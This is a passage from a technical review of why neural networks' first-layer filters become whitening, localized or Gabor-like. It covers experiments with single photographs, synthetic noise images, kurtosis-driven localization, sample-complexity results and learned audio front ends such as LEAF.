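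This also explains the peak at intermediate frequencies. In photographs, low frequencies have the largest variance and high frequencies the smallest. At steps 100 and 1,000, the middle component has the highest sensitivity because the strongest one has already settled at a low value and the weakest one has barely begun to grow. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) also analysed convolutional networks without nonlinearities in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, and found that these networks learn the structure of their images in distinct stages, through the way the images and the network's design interact.

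### Testing the formula on real networks

The simple network differs greatly from a real classifier, so the formula has to be tested on real ones. Chowers and Weiss fitted it to trained networks by keeping the learning rate constant and searching for the number of steps that gave the best match. The average correlation between the formula and the measured profile was 0.94 for CIFAR-10, 0.96 for CelebA and 0.90 for five networks trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.1 for random starting filters. Because the number of steps is fitted and may differ from the number used in training, the formula predicts the shapes a profile can take but not when each one will appear.

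Trained first layers also reduced the correlation between different positions in the image, as partial whitening should. The colours at positions ten pixels apart had a correlation above 0.5. Random filters left this almost unchanged, trained filters reduced it to about 0.2, and filters designed for perfect whitening reduced it to zero.

The first of these figures conflicts with the proof's assumption that different patches of an image are uncorrelated. The assumption about the labels has better support. Chowers and Weiss found that the correlations between class labels and the energy of patches in each principal component were all close to zero, both for CIFAR-10 and for ten classes of ImageNet.

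They then changed the variances and the relation between patches and labels separately. To change only the variances, they multiplied every patch by a constant factor along one principal component, and the measured profile changed as the formula predicted. To change the relation between patches and labels, they ranked the CIFAR-10 images by their energy in one component and divided the ranking into ten classes. When they used the 15th component, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to about zero. The first layer can therefore adapt to a task that depends on simple properties of patches, but ordinary object classes apparently depend on these properties too little to change the profile much.

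### What the energy profile leaves open

Whitening leaves a rotation of the filters undetermined, and ICA has to find it. This rotation doesn't change the energy profile. For the patches made from two coin tosses, the filters that recover the coins are (−1/8, 3/8) and (3/8, −1/8), while the whitening filters from PCA are about (0.18, 0.18) and (0.35, −0.35). Both pairs have the energy profile (0.18, 0.35), but only the first pair separates the independent causes.

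For photographs, the edge filters from ICA, the gratings from PCA and the noise-like filters from random whitening all have the same profile. The results of Chowers and Weiss therefore explain why first layers approach whitening, but not why individual filters in AlexNet are localized and oriented. Their simple network could not have shown this either, because all its filters learn the same change. Their random-label tests used 3 by 3 filters, which are too small to contain a recognizable Gabor function, so the tests do not show whether a network like AlexNet would learn edges from random labels.

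The formula uses only variances and correlations, which do not determine edges. The rotation must therefore come from something the formula omits, such as the ReLU combined with the non-Gaussian structure of the images.

### Filters learned from a single photograph

If early filters reflect general statistics of patches, a network should not need many photographs to learn them. Asano and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet on a single image. They cut more than a million pieces from it, as small as a thousandth of its area, and randomly changed their size, angle, colour and contrast. They used three methods of self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. Two of them were RotNet, which rotates each picture by a multiple of 90 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle, and DeepCluster, which trains it to predict which group of similar images a picture belongs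 to.

To measure what each layer had learned, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on the layer's output to recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of these classifiers in per cent.

| Training of the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 14.1 |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 21.0 |
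| DeepCluster, 1.28 million photographs | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 30.6 |
| Labels, 1.28 million photographs | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 50.5 |

The first layer did slightly better after training on one photograph than after training on all of ImageNet with labels. The second layer scored within a point of DeepCluster trained on 1.28 million photographs, but almost five points below training with labels. By the fifth layer, training on one photograph had lost most of its advantage over random weights.

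The first-layer filters resembled those of ordinary classifiers, with Gabor-like edges and blobs of colour, but their appearance did not predict how useful they were. A third method, BiGAN, which learns by generating images, produced many edge detectors, while many of DeepCluster's filters were nearly identical small points, yet the two methods' first layers were about equally accurate.

The result is less surprising given how little data ICA and sparse coding need. The photograph had 2,560 by 1,920 pixels, almost twice as many as Olshausen and Field's ten photographs combined. A photograph was also not essential, since a drawing of 600 by 225 pixels gave a first-layer accuracy of 19.7% with DeepCluster, although the filters learned from it were less crisp.

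The random changes provided some of the variety the network needed. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, training on identical copies of the drawing produced a first layer about as good as one with random weights (57.9% against 57.8%). Changes of scale alone raised this to 67.9%, changes of angle to 61.4%, and changes of colour and contrast to 58.9%. Rescaling helped most, perhaps because it shows the network the same edges at many sizes, and photographs have similar statistics at every scale.

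### Artificial images with chosen statistics

Photographs contain many kinds of natural structure at once, so training on them cannot show which statistics a network needs. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained networks on artificial images whose statistics they controlled. Each network learned to give similar outputs for two altered crops of the same image and different outputs for crops of different images. Baradad and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on one of its last layers to recognize photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

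The simplest artificial images were noise with a power spectrum like that of photographs. The rate at which amplitude falls with frequency was drawn at random for each image, separately for the horizontal and vertical directions. A second kind matched the heavy-tailed histograms of wavelet coefficients, which are the responses of filters at several scales and orientations. The density of a coefficient c was proportional to exp(−|c/α|^β), with β between 0.4 and 0.8, so the tails were heavier than those of a Laplace distribution, for which β is 1. Other versions added realistic distributions of colour. Another kind, called dead leaves images, consisted of random shapes that cover one another.

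The last large group of artificial images came from an untrained StyleGAN, a network for generating images. Its weights started out random and were then changed step by step. A high-frequency version used wavelets as its filters and added noise with a natural spectrum. A sparse version concentrated this noise in parts of the image, and an oriented version reused the same wavelets across its channels to produce visible oriented structures.

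In *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same kinds of images. The table lists the percentage accuracy on the 100 classes in both studies.

| Training images | Baradad and colleagues | Choi, Torralba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet-100) | 63 | |
| StyleGAN, oriented | 43 | 39 |
| StyleGAN, high-frequency | 42 | 40 |
| Dead leaves with textures | 41 | 41 |
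| Spectrum, colour and wavelets | 40 | 39 |
| StyleGAN, sparse | 40 | 39 |
| Dead leaves, mixed shapes | 39 | 41 |
| Dead leaves, rotated squares | 37 | 41 |
| Spectrum and colour | 37 | 38 |
| Dead leaves, upright squares | 35 | 39 |
| StyleGAN, default | 34 | 35 |
| Wavelets only | 31 | 34 |
| Spectrum only | 31 | 31 |
| None (random weights) | 21 | |

As further controls, Baradad and colleagues trained the classifier directly on pixels, which gave 9% accuracy, and on the images' average colours, which gave 5%. Noise with a natural spectrum has no edges, yet training on it raised accuracy from 21% to 31%. Colour and wavelet statistics together added another 8 or 9 points. Most of this gain came from colour, with the wavelet histograms contributing 3 points in the first study and 1 in the second.

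The sparse version of StyleGAN did slightly worse than the high-frequency version in both studies, but the differences were small, and results for the same images changed by up to four points between studies. This kind of sparsity by itself therefore probably made no measurable difference. The images were also sparse in a different sense from ICA coefficients, because whole regions had little contrast.

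The best-performing images also changed, from oriented StyleGAN images in 2021 to dead leaves in the repetition. Default StyleGAN images and images with only a natural spectrum or only wavelet statistics remained near the bottom of the table, which suggests that matching one of these statistics is not enough to do well.

Baradad and colleagues also trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on 1.3 million images of each kind and tested it on all 1,000 classes. Oriented StyleGAN images gave 38.1% accuracy, the combination of spectrum, colour and wavelets 35.3%, fractals 23.9% and dead leaves 20.0%. Mixing four kinds of artificial images gave 40.1%, compared with 67.5% for ImageNet photographs and 4.4% for random weights. Dead leaves images contain sharp edges and occlusion, which the noise images lack, so edges mattered less in this test than variety of texture and colour.

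The accuracy gap between training on artificial images and training on photographs was much smaller for tasks that depend less on familiar objects. On satellite images of land use, training on oriented StyleGAN images gave 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for ImageNet. On tissue samples, it gave 81%, compared with 80% for ImageNet.

To find out what makes artificial images useful, Baradad and colleagues correlated accuracy with several properties of each collection. Accuracy was lower for collections whose colours differed more from ImageNet's (r = −0.57). It was only weakly related to the slope of the power spectrum, as long as the slope stayed in the natural range. Diversity mattered more, as they found by describing all images with the features of a network trained on photographs and measuring how much of the range of real images each artificial collection covered. This coverage correlated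 strongly with accuracy (r = 0.83). The proportion of artificial images that looked realistic by the same features correlated negatively with accuracy (r = −0.67), because the most realistic collections, such as scenes from a computer game, were also the least varied.

These experiments tested layers near the end of the network, so they do not show which images would give the best first-layer filters. But the features do seem to reflect the structure of the training images. A network trained on dead leaves images made only of upright squares learned features that responded only to horizontal and vertical structure.

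### Procedural images in recent work

In 2021, networks trained on even the best artificial images were far less accurate at recognizing ImageNet classes than networks trained on photographs. More recent experiments have tested newer networks and examined more precisely what the artificial images lack. *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025) studied networks trained only on procedural images, which a program draws from rules and random numbers. Larger networks were more accurate on ImageNet and showed no sign of fitting peculiarities of the artificial images. On 7 of 10 collections of medical images, the networks matched or exceeded the best earlier result of a ResNet trained in the usual way.

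Choi, Torralba and colleagues proposed a new measure of how natural a collection of images is. They used a model trained on photographs to estimate the probability of any image. Photographs vary widely in probability, from simple scenes with few details, which are the most probable, to dense textures, which are the least. A useful collection of artificial images should therefore have the same distribution of probabilities as photographs, because a collection of only highly probable images would be too simple.

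For each artificial image, they calculated the fraction of photographs that are more probable than it. If the artificial images match photographs in probability, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The measure is the average distance between the sorted fractions and evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise is less probable than almost every photograph, so all its fractions are close to 1 and its distance is 0.5, the largest possible value.

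They trained a vision transformer, a newer type of network that does not rely on convolution, on each of nine collections. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 20.3% for Gaussian noise to 29.2% for one set of images from a diffusion model, and collections with a smaller distance tended to give higher accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.87). The distance predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.82 points, compared with 0.91 for an older measure that compares averages and covariances of image features. When they left out the three collections most like noise, the difference was larger, with errors of 0.99 and 1.66. Several of the best collections came from generators that had learned from photographs, so the experiment does not show that simple rules can reach the same accuracy.

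The new measure is much less closely related to accuracy for the images from 2021. Across all 14 kinds that Choi, Torralba and colleagues tested again, its rank correlation with accuracy on the 100 classes works out at only −0.26. Wavelet images matched the probabilities of photographs much better than default StyleGAN images did (a distance of 0.17 against 0.48), but trained a slightly worse network. The correlation was −0.80 within each of the dead leaves, statistical and StyleGAN families, but each family had only four members, so one random ordering in six would give a correlation at least that strong in the expected direction.

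## Which statistics make gradient descent learn localized filters

Variances and correlations alone do not explain why a classifier's first-layer filters are localized. To find out which other statistics lead to localized filters, several researchers trained very small networks on artificial inputs whose statistics they could set exactly. Some then looked for the same effects in networks trained on photographs.

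### Sharp and blurred inputs with the same covariance

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, used a network with 100 hidden units, each connected to all the pixels of a 28 by 28 image. Nothing in this design restricts a filter to a small region. To make an image, they drew a smooth Gaussian pattern z and computed each pixel as

x = ψ(gz)/Z,

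where ψ is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and Z keeps the variance at 1. If the gain g is small, x is nearly proportional to z, and the image is a Gaussian blur. If g is large, most pixels take one of two values, and sharp borders separate bright regions from dark ones.

The network had to sort these images into two classes that differed only in correlation length, the distance over which pixels resemble one another. This length was about 3 pixels in one class and 6 in the other. The network classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of its units, those that detected the longer correlations, developed localized filters. The other units' filters were combinations of a few fine gratings that covered the whole image.

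For comparison, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images with exactly the same covariances. It was only slightly less accurate, but none of its filters became localized. They measured localization by the inverse participation ratio,

Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²,

which is 1 for a filter with a single nonzero weight and about 0.002 for a grating that fills a 28 by 28 image. For the Gaussian images, this ratio stayed near zero throughout training.

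A simplified version of the network shows where the difference arises. In a single unit whose nonlinearity is a cubic polynomial, the average change in the weights has one term that depends on the covariances C and another that depends on the fourth-order cumulant,

E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ] − (CᵢⱼCₖₗ + CᵢₖCⱼₗ + CᵢₗCⱼₖ).

The cumulant is the average product of four pixels minus the value that a Gaussian with the same covariances would give. When all four are the same pixel and its variance is 1, the cumulant is that pixel's excess kurtosis. When Ingrosso and Goldt included both terms, the filter became more localized as the gain increased, but without the cumulant term it did not become localized at any gain.

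The networks still learned from the covariances first. Early in training, a network trained on the Gaussian images classified the sharp images as accurately as one trained on the sharp images themselves. Their accuracies diverged only when the filters began to localize.

### How one ReLU neuron becomes localized

*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) analyzes which non-Gaussian inputs lead to localized filters. It reduces the network to one neuron with output ReLU(w·x), trained to return 1 for inputs with long-range correlations and 0 for inputs with short-range ones. Each input is a row of values joined into a ring, so that all positions are equivalent. The theory also assumes that distant values are nearly independent and that x and −x are equally likely.

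Under sign symmetry, the average squared error works out as

½ − ½ E₁|w·x| + ¼ wᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w.

Here Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the classes with long and short correlations, and E₁ is the average over the class with long correlations. The last term depends only on covariances. Higher-order statistics enter only through the average absolute response, E₁|w·x|, which training increases. At a variance of 1, this average is lower for a Laplace variable than for a Gaussian, and highest for a variable that is always +1 or −1. Training therefore favours responses with light tails, unlike sparse coding, which favours heavy tails.

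Early in training, the weights change according to

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(a) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w,

where τ is the learning rate. For inputs with variance 1, aᵢ is the correlation between input i and the response w·x in the class with long correlations. The function φ, which Lufkin and colleagues call the amplifier, turns each correlation into a rate of growth:

φ(a) = E[x · erf(x · a/√(2(1 − a²)))],

where erf is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The formula comes from asking how often the neuron is active for each value of one input. No single weight dominates at first, so once that input is fixed, the rest of the weighted sum is roughly Gaussian, which gives the probability that the total is positive.

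For three kinds of input with variance 1, the formula gives these growth rates:

| Correlation a | Always +1 or −1 (excess kurtosis −2) | Gaussian (excess kurtosis 0) | Zero 80% of the time, otherwise ±2.24 (excess kurtosis 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

With Gaussian inputs, a correlation four times as high gives exactly four times the growth. With two-valued inputs it gives about five times the growth, and with the sparse inputs less than three times. For small a and an excess kurtosis of k,

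φ(a) ≈ 0.80 · (a − ka³/6),

so a negative k makes the amplifier rise faster than a straight line, and a positive k makes it rise more slowly.

This difference determines the shape of the filter. Multiplying w by Σ₁ averages the weights over each neighbourhood, so a neighbourhood with large random starting weights has a higher correlation with the response. If the amplifier rises faster than linearly, the weights there grow more than in proportion to that correlation, while the second term in the equation shrinks weights only in proportion to their size. The advantage compounds until one bump remains. If the amplifier is linear, no neighbourhood gains this advantage, and the filter becomes a sinusoid. If it rises more slowly than linearly, it holds back the largest weights, which also prevents a bump.

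Lufkin and colleagues therefore claim that sufficiently negative excess kurtosis of the individual input values produces localized filters and sufficiently positive excess kurtosis prevents them. The rule is less precise when excess kurtosis is near zero, because the amplifier can rise slowly at first and faster later.

The claim was tested on inputs whose kurtosis could be adjusted while keeping similar correlations. Across 30 random starts for each setting, a single neuron had an inverse participation ratio close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and near zero when it was positive. A network with 10 hidden units showed the same pattern, learning sharply localized filters at an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and slow waves at 3.28. For two-valued inputs, the equation also predicted the exact position of the bump in 26 of 28 runs.

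When the second layer could learn too, the results were less uniform. At −1.17, some filters were less sharply localized than a single neuron's, and others were not localized at all. At 3.28, the filters were still not localized, but they oscillated faster.

### Kurtosis of pixels and kurtosis of responses

The claim above is about the tails of single input values, while the work on sparse coding (Olshausen and Field) and ICA (Bell and Sejnowski) linked localized filters to heavy tails in coefficients or filter responses. The same data can have light-tailed pixels and heavy-tailed responses, so these results don't necessarily contradict that work.

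In a row of pixels that are each +1 or −1, with the value changing at one position in ten, each pixel has an excess kurtosis of −2. An edge detector that subtracts a pixel from its neighbour returns zero 90% of the time and otherwise 2 or −2, so its response has an excess kurtosis of 1/0.1 − 3 = 7. A filter that averages three neighbours usually returns +1 or −1, and its response has an excess kurtosis of about −1.8. The average of a very long stretch is almost Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis near zero. Both small filters are localized, but a method that favours heavy tails would choose the edge detector, while the ReLU neuron in this task favours the light-tailed average of three.

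The same reasoning explains why heavy-tailed pixels prevent localization in this model. Mixing many such pixels brings the response closer to a Gaussian, which has lighter tails than any one of them, so the neuron spreads its weights. ICA instead finds filters whose responses are far from Gaussian, with either heavier or lighter tails. Lufkin and colleagues report that ICA found localized filters on inputs with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, although their theory predicts that the neuron will not learn any on these inputs. Ingrosso and Goldt observed the shift toward lighter tails directly, with the excess kurtosis of the responses falling from about zero to negative values as their filters localized.

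Heavy-tailed responses can also occur without any localized filters. Lufkin and colleagues proved this for elliptical data, which photographs resemble because of shared contrast. In such data, the average of the inputs that activate the neuron is always proportional to Σ₁w, however heavy the tails are. The weights then change in proportion to

cΣ₁w − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w,

where c is a number that depends on the tails and on the current size of w. Translation invariance makes sinusoids the principal components of both classes. If a sinusoid has variance λ₁ in the class with long correlations and λ₀ in the other, its weight grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to cλ₁ − λ₀ − λ₁. Training can settle only when this rate is zero for every frequency still in the filter, so they must all satisfy λ₀/λ₁ = c − 1. Since the ratio normally differs between frequencies, only one remains, and the filter is a sinusoid.

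Simulations agreed with the proof for three elliptical distributions. In one, a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, the responses had infinite kurtosis, but the neuron still learned a wave that spanned the whole input. Fitted sinusoids differed from the learned filters by 4% to 10%. Heavy tails from shared contrast alone would therefore not make this neuron learn a localized filter.

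The model does not explain why first-layer filters have a preferred orientation and phase. Its filters are bumps with neither property, and the derivation covers only one neuron early in training. Lufkin and colleagues suggest that modelling noise in the responses might help explain orientation. When they filtered the inputs by subtracting its surroundings from each value, the simulated filters developed positive and negative parts, but this case is hard to analyse.

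They also did not test natural images, and the rule is not straightforward to apply to them. In Bell and Sejnowski's photographs, pixels had a mean excess kurtosis of 4.5 after symmetric whitening, which would rule out localized filters if the rule held for such data. But the theory requires distant pixels to be nearly independent, which these are not, and whitening removes the correlations that distinguish the two classes. The rule about the sign of pixel kurtosis is best understood as a result about this task and this neuron. The more general result is that non-Gaussian structure can localize a filter when covariances alone cannot.

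### Response kurtosis in networks trained on photographs

Fully connected networks do not usually develop localized filters when they learn to classify photographs, but pruning can produce them. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained such a network on small ImageNet pictures, removed the 30% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again. After ten rounds, 2.8% of the weights remained, and many units had kept weights to pixels that were close together. The same procedure on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance as the pictures left weights scattered without obvious structure.

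The kurtosis of the responses rose almost steadily over the rounds of pruning. Random pruning caused no such rise, so removing weights was not enough. Doing all the pruning in a single round increased both kurtosis and localization, but by less than pruning over several rounds. Response kurtosis therefore rises as filters localize on photographs, whereas it falls in the correlation-length task. The surviving weights also formed different patterns from those of ICA, which Redman and colleagues attribute to the difference between classifying images and reconstructing them.

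However, training on non-Gaussian photographs does not always produce localized filters. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) studied contrastive learning, the method that Baradad and colleagues used to train networks on pairs of altered crops. Torralba and Weiss analyzed a network with one layer of filters, a squaring or ReLU step, an average over the whole image, and a final linear layer. They proved that sinusoidal filters are optimal in this network for several simple kinds of alteration and any images with translation-invariant statistics.

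The averaging step explains much of this result. Averaging a sinusoid's squared response over the image gives the power at one frequency, which stays the same when the image moves sideways, provided the image wraps around at its edges. In a large image, each frequency's amplitude and phase come from a sum over so many pixels that they behave almost like those of Gaussian noise. Dividing each power by its expected value gives uncorrelated outputs with equal variance, as the training objective requires. In experiments on several sets of images, gradient descent also found sinusoids. Whether a network uses the structure that ICA finds therefore depends partly on its task and design.

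Edge filters appear in ordinary classifiers, and Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) tracked when in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*. They trained AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 on ImageNet and saved the weights at 50 points during training. At each point they applied the first-layer filters to random patches, rescaled each filter's responses to a variance of 1, and averaged the excess kurtosis. This average was low at first in all three networks, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. Rough Gabor filters appeared in AlexNet during the same interval and became sharper afterwards.

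The timing fits the idea that these networks find edges by moving towards non-Gaussian responses, but it does not show that kurtosis drives the change. Part of the rise in kurtosis could come from partial whitening. Even random whitening filters have responses close to a Laplace distribution, so kurtosis can increase as a layer becomes less sensitive to low frequencies, even if no edges form. Comparing the trained filters with random ones that have the same energy profile would separate the two effects.

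### How much data a hidden direction requires

Higher-order statistics take more data to learn than correlations do. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt used a simple model to measure how much more. Its d-dimensional inputs are Gaussian in every direction except one, along which a hidden variable adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Whitening then equalizes the variance in all directions, so PCA cannot find the non-Gaussian one.

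Let α be the overlap between a filter and the hidden direction, both of length 1. In d dimensions, a random filter starts with an overlap of about 1/√d. Since the data are white and the hidden variable is symmetric, the lowest-order term in the loss that depends on α is proportional to α⁴. The slope is therefore proportional to α³, which is tiny at the start. With 100 dimensions, α starts at about 0.1 and α³ at about 0.001.

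In a rough calculation for gradient descent with one new sample per step and step size η, the overlap grows by a fraction of about ηα² = η/d per step. Each sample also pushes the filter in a random direction, and restoring the filter to length 1 then shrinks the overlap by a fraction of about η²d. The overlap therefore grows overall only if η is below about 1/d². At that step size, doubling the overlap takes about d/η = d³ steps. If the loss contained a term in α², as it does when the direction has a larger variance than the others, the same calculation would give only about d steps.

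The table shows how the requirements grow with d. The last column is for patches of 12 by 12 pixels and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Samples needed | For d = 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 144 |
| Smoothed gradient descent, matched to the data | d² | 21,000 |
| Plain gradient descent | d³ | 3 million |
| FastICA | d⁴ | 430 million |

FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, updates the filter from a large batch of data. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt proved that a single update from a random start needs about d⁴ samples to find the direction. With between d³ and d⁴ samples, the update makes partial progress, which becomes negligible as d grows.

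Smoothed gradient descent replaces the loss at the current filter with an average over filters some distance away, where the loss is less flat. This reduces the number of samples needed to d², the fewest that any reasonably fast algorithm can achieve. It works only if the function that measures non-Gaussianity suits the data, and in practice nobody knows the right function in advance. Excess kurtosis is suitable in this model, but with the functions that FastICA normally uses, smoothing does not improve on d³.

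Learning filters from photographs takes fewer samples than learning them from this model. Bell and Sejnowski found edges in 144-dimensional patches using only 17,595 samples, though they went through them 30 times. When Ricci, Bardone and Goldt ran FastICA on ImageNet patches, it made no progress with 2d samples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d². They ruled out a lopsided distribution of responses as the explanation, because FastICA's symmetric functions cannot detect it. Replacing the model's two-valued hidden variable with a Laplace variable did not change the number of samples it required. The most likely reason for the difference is that images are more strongly non-Gaussian than the model. The fourth moment of image responses to a Gabor filter, divided by the fourth moment for a random filter, appeared to approach a value higher than the Laplace variable's ratio of 2, but the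 estimate had not fully settled.

The requirement of d³ samples for ICA can also apply to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) derives the same minimum for learning a higher-order direction whose hidden variable is uncorrelated with the one behind the pairwise structure. In that case, the model learns pairwise statistics long before higher-order ones. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) reports the same order for networks trained on artificial data with adjustable cumulants.

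### Amplitude first, then phase

For translation-invariant images, pairwise statistics correspond to Fourier amplitudes and higher-order statistics to phases. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) used this to test which information a network relies on during training. They trained a network with 30 hidden units to distinguish cotton from lace in 16-by-16-pixel patches of photographs. They then tested it on ordinary patches and on patches with phases swapped between the two materials.

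At first, the network did about equally well on both sets, so it was using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on the ordinary ones, which means it had begun to use phases.

To measure how hard phases are to learn alone, Ricci, Merger and Goldt built artificial inputs with N values. One class was Gaussian noise. In the other, they changed the phase θ of a single frequency to

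θ + ε sin θ + U,

where ε sets the strength of the change and U is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random. The term ε sin θ makes some phases more common than others. The random quarter turns hide this preference from the covariances, so the two classes differ only from the fourth-order statistics on.

For whitened inputs, the loss again depends on the fourth power of the overlap, so the earlier calculation applies. Ricci, Merger and Goldt proved that gradient descent with one new input per step fails if it takes far fewer than N³ steps and succeeds with about N³(log N)² steps. N³ is about 17 million for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels (N = 256) and more than a billion for 32 by 32 pixels.

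### Why a falling spectrum speeds up the learning of phases

The network trained on textures showed no such long delay between amplitude and phase. Unlike the whitened inputs, real images have a power spectrum that falls steeply with frequency, so Ricci, Merger and Goldt changed the spectrum and kept the phases the same. They trained networks on three versions of the cotton and lace patches: the originals, patches with every amplitude set to one, and patches in which the lace was given the amplitudes of the cotton. In the second and third versions, only phases distinguish the materials.

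Flat amplitudes considerably delayed the start of learning. The network started much sooner with shared natural amplitudes, even though these amplitudes carried no information about the class. The effect appeared with patches 8, 16 and 32 pixels across. It also appeared in ResNet18, on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes and on CIFAR-100 with two different training algorithms. All three versions of the ImageNet pictures had the same mean and standard deviation, so a difference in overall contrast cannot explain the result.

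The size of the learning signal depends on the leading term of the loss, which is proportional to λ²α⁴. Here λ is the variance of the inputs along the frequency that carries the phase information, and α is the filter's overlap with that frequency. For a random filter, α² is about 1/N, so the term is about λ²/N². If the data are white, λ is 1 and the term is about 1/N², or 0.000015 for N = 256.

In a steep spectrum, a few low frequencies hold most of the variance, and their variances grow with the size of the input. If λ is about √N, or 16 in this example, the term becomes 1/N, or 0.004, which is 256 times as large as before. A term in α² would start at the same size. In the rough calculation above, λ² cancels the factor of 1/N that made growth slow, so the number of steps needed to find the direction falls from about N³ to about N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

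The filter also has fewer directions to search. It first turns towards the few high-variance frequencies that both classes share, including the one with the informative phase. Its overlap with that frequency is then large enough for the fourth-order signal to guide learning. The filter then loses the other frequencies, which do not help to tell the classes apart.

A simulation with N = 300 and six high-variance frequencies followed this course. By 100,000 steps, the filter was concentrated on those six frequencies as a group. The loss began to fall only after about a million steps, when the filter narrowed to the informative frequency. The filter settled on that frequency within N³ (27 million) steps. With white inputs, that many steps would not reliably have produced even a partial overlap with it.

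Unlike the N³ result, which is a theorem, the speed-up is a conjecture. Ricci, Merger and Goldt calculated the average course of learning but not the random fluctuations around it. They also replaced the smooth spectrum with a few large variances and many equal small ones, and placed the informative phase at one of the large ones. The argument does not predict a speed-up for phase information carried only by fine detail. Edges should benefit, because they align phases across both low and high frequencies.

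Whitening the data in advance, as FastICA does, removes the differences in variance that speed up learning in this model. Bell and Sejnowski found the opposite with infomax, which learned much more slowly from unwhitened patches. But infomax had to learn 144 filters that both whiten and separate the data, whereas a single filter in the classification task needs only one useful direction.

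## Filters learned by networks trained on raw sound

Some audio networks take a raw waveform as input. Their first layer is a bank of filters that slide along the recording, as an image classifier's first filters slide across a photograph. Engineers call this bank and the few simple steps after it the front end. The ICA filters and kernels that Lewicki and Smith learned from natural sounds suggest what the bank should contain, if training on a task picks up the same statistics as efficient coding.

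### A prediction about bandwidth

The filters should be band-pass, each responding to one range of frequencies, and those with higher centre frequencies should usually have wider ranges. If sharpness rises with slope k, as it does for ICA filters, bandwidth is proportional to f¹⁻ᵏ, where f is the centre frequency. The best slope for English speech is 0.75, which makes bandwidth grow by a factor of 1.4 between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz.

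As with ICA, the slope should be lowest for environmental sounds and highest for animal calls, with speech in between. A full test would train the same network from random weights on each kind of sound and fit k to the resulting filters.

The spacing of centre frequencies is a less useful test, because filters spaced evenly in hertz would match ICA on fixed windows, and filters spaced evenly in octaves would match the auditory nerve.

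### Early networks on waveforms

Most audio networks receive log-mel features instead of waveforms, so these features are the baseline for a learned front end. They are the logarithms of the power in overlapping frequency bands. The bands are spaced on the mel scale of perceived pitch, which puts more of them at low frequencies.

In 2014, Dieleman and Schrauwen trained convolutional networks to tag music from either spectrograms or waveforms. Lee, Park and colleagues (2017) report in *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* that the waveform network's first filters were several hundred samples long. The network learned to divide sound into frequency bands without being programmed to, but it did not outperform the one trained on spectrograms. *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms* (2017) compares the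 uneven spacing of the learned frequencies to the mel scale.

*Automatic Instrument Recognition in Polyphonic Music Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes a network that also learned filters that appeared to follow an auditory scale. Many of these filters were shifted copies of one another. Lee and colleagues explain that long filters need such copies because a steady tone reaches successive positions of the filter at different phases, and the layer has to recognize the tone at every phase. ICA on fixed windows returns shifted copies for a similar reason.

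In *Learning the speech front-end with raw waveform CLDNNs*, Sainath, Weiss and colleagues (2015) trained a network on the raw waveforms of more than 2,000 hours of speech and matched the accuracy of log-mel features. The network combined convolutional layers with layers that carry information forward in time. But its first filters started as gammatones, a standard approximation to the filters of the inner ear, so their final shapes are weak evidence of the filters a network would learn from speech alone.

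*Learning Multiscale Features Directly From Waveforms* (2016) comes closer to testing whether bandwidth grows with frequency, as efficient coding predicts. Its speech network had filters of several lengths side by side. The designers chose the lengths, but training determined which frequencies each length covered. The long filters learned low frequencies and the short ones learned high frequencies. Since short filters have wide bands, bandwidth grew with frequency. When all the filters had the same length, training spread them across the whole spectrum.

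### The design of LEAF

Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021), in *LEAF*, reduced the number of weights to learn by requiring every filter to be a Gabor function,

φ(t) = e^(2πiηt) · e^(−t²/2σ²) / (√(2π) σ).

Training adjusts only each filter's centre frequency η and duration σ, so a bank of 40 filters, each 401 samples or about 25 ms long, has 80 adjustable numbers instead of 16,040. The front end then squares the magnitude of each complex response, which gives the energy in that band regardless of phase. A smoothing filter of adjustable width reduces the output to 100 values per second. The front end then divides each value by a power of its recent running average and compresses the result, using settings that are also learned. This last step resembles divisive normalization, except that it uses the band's own past instead of the responses of neighbouring filters.

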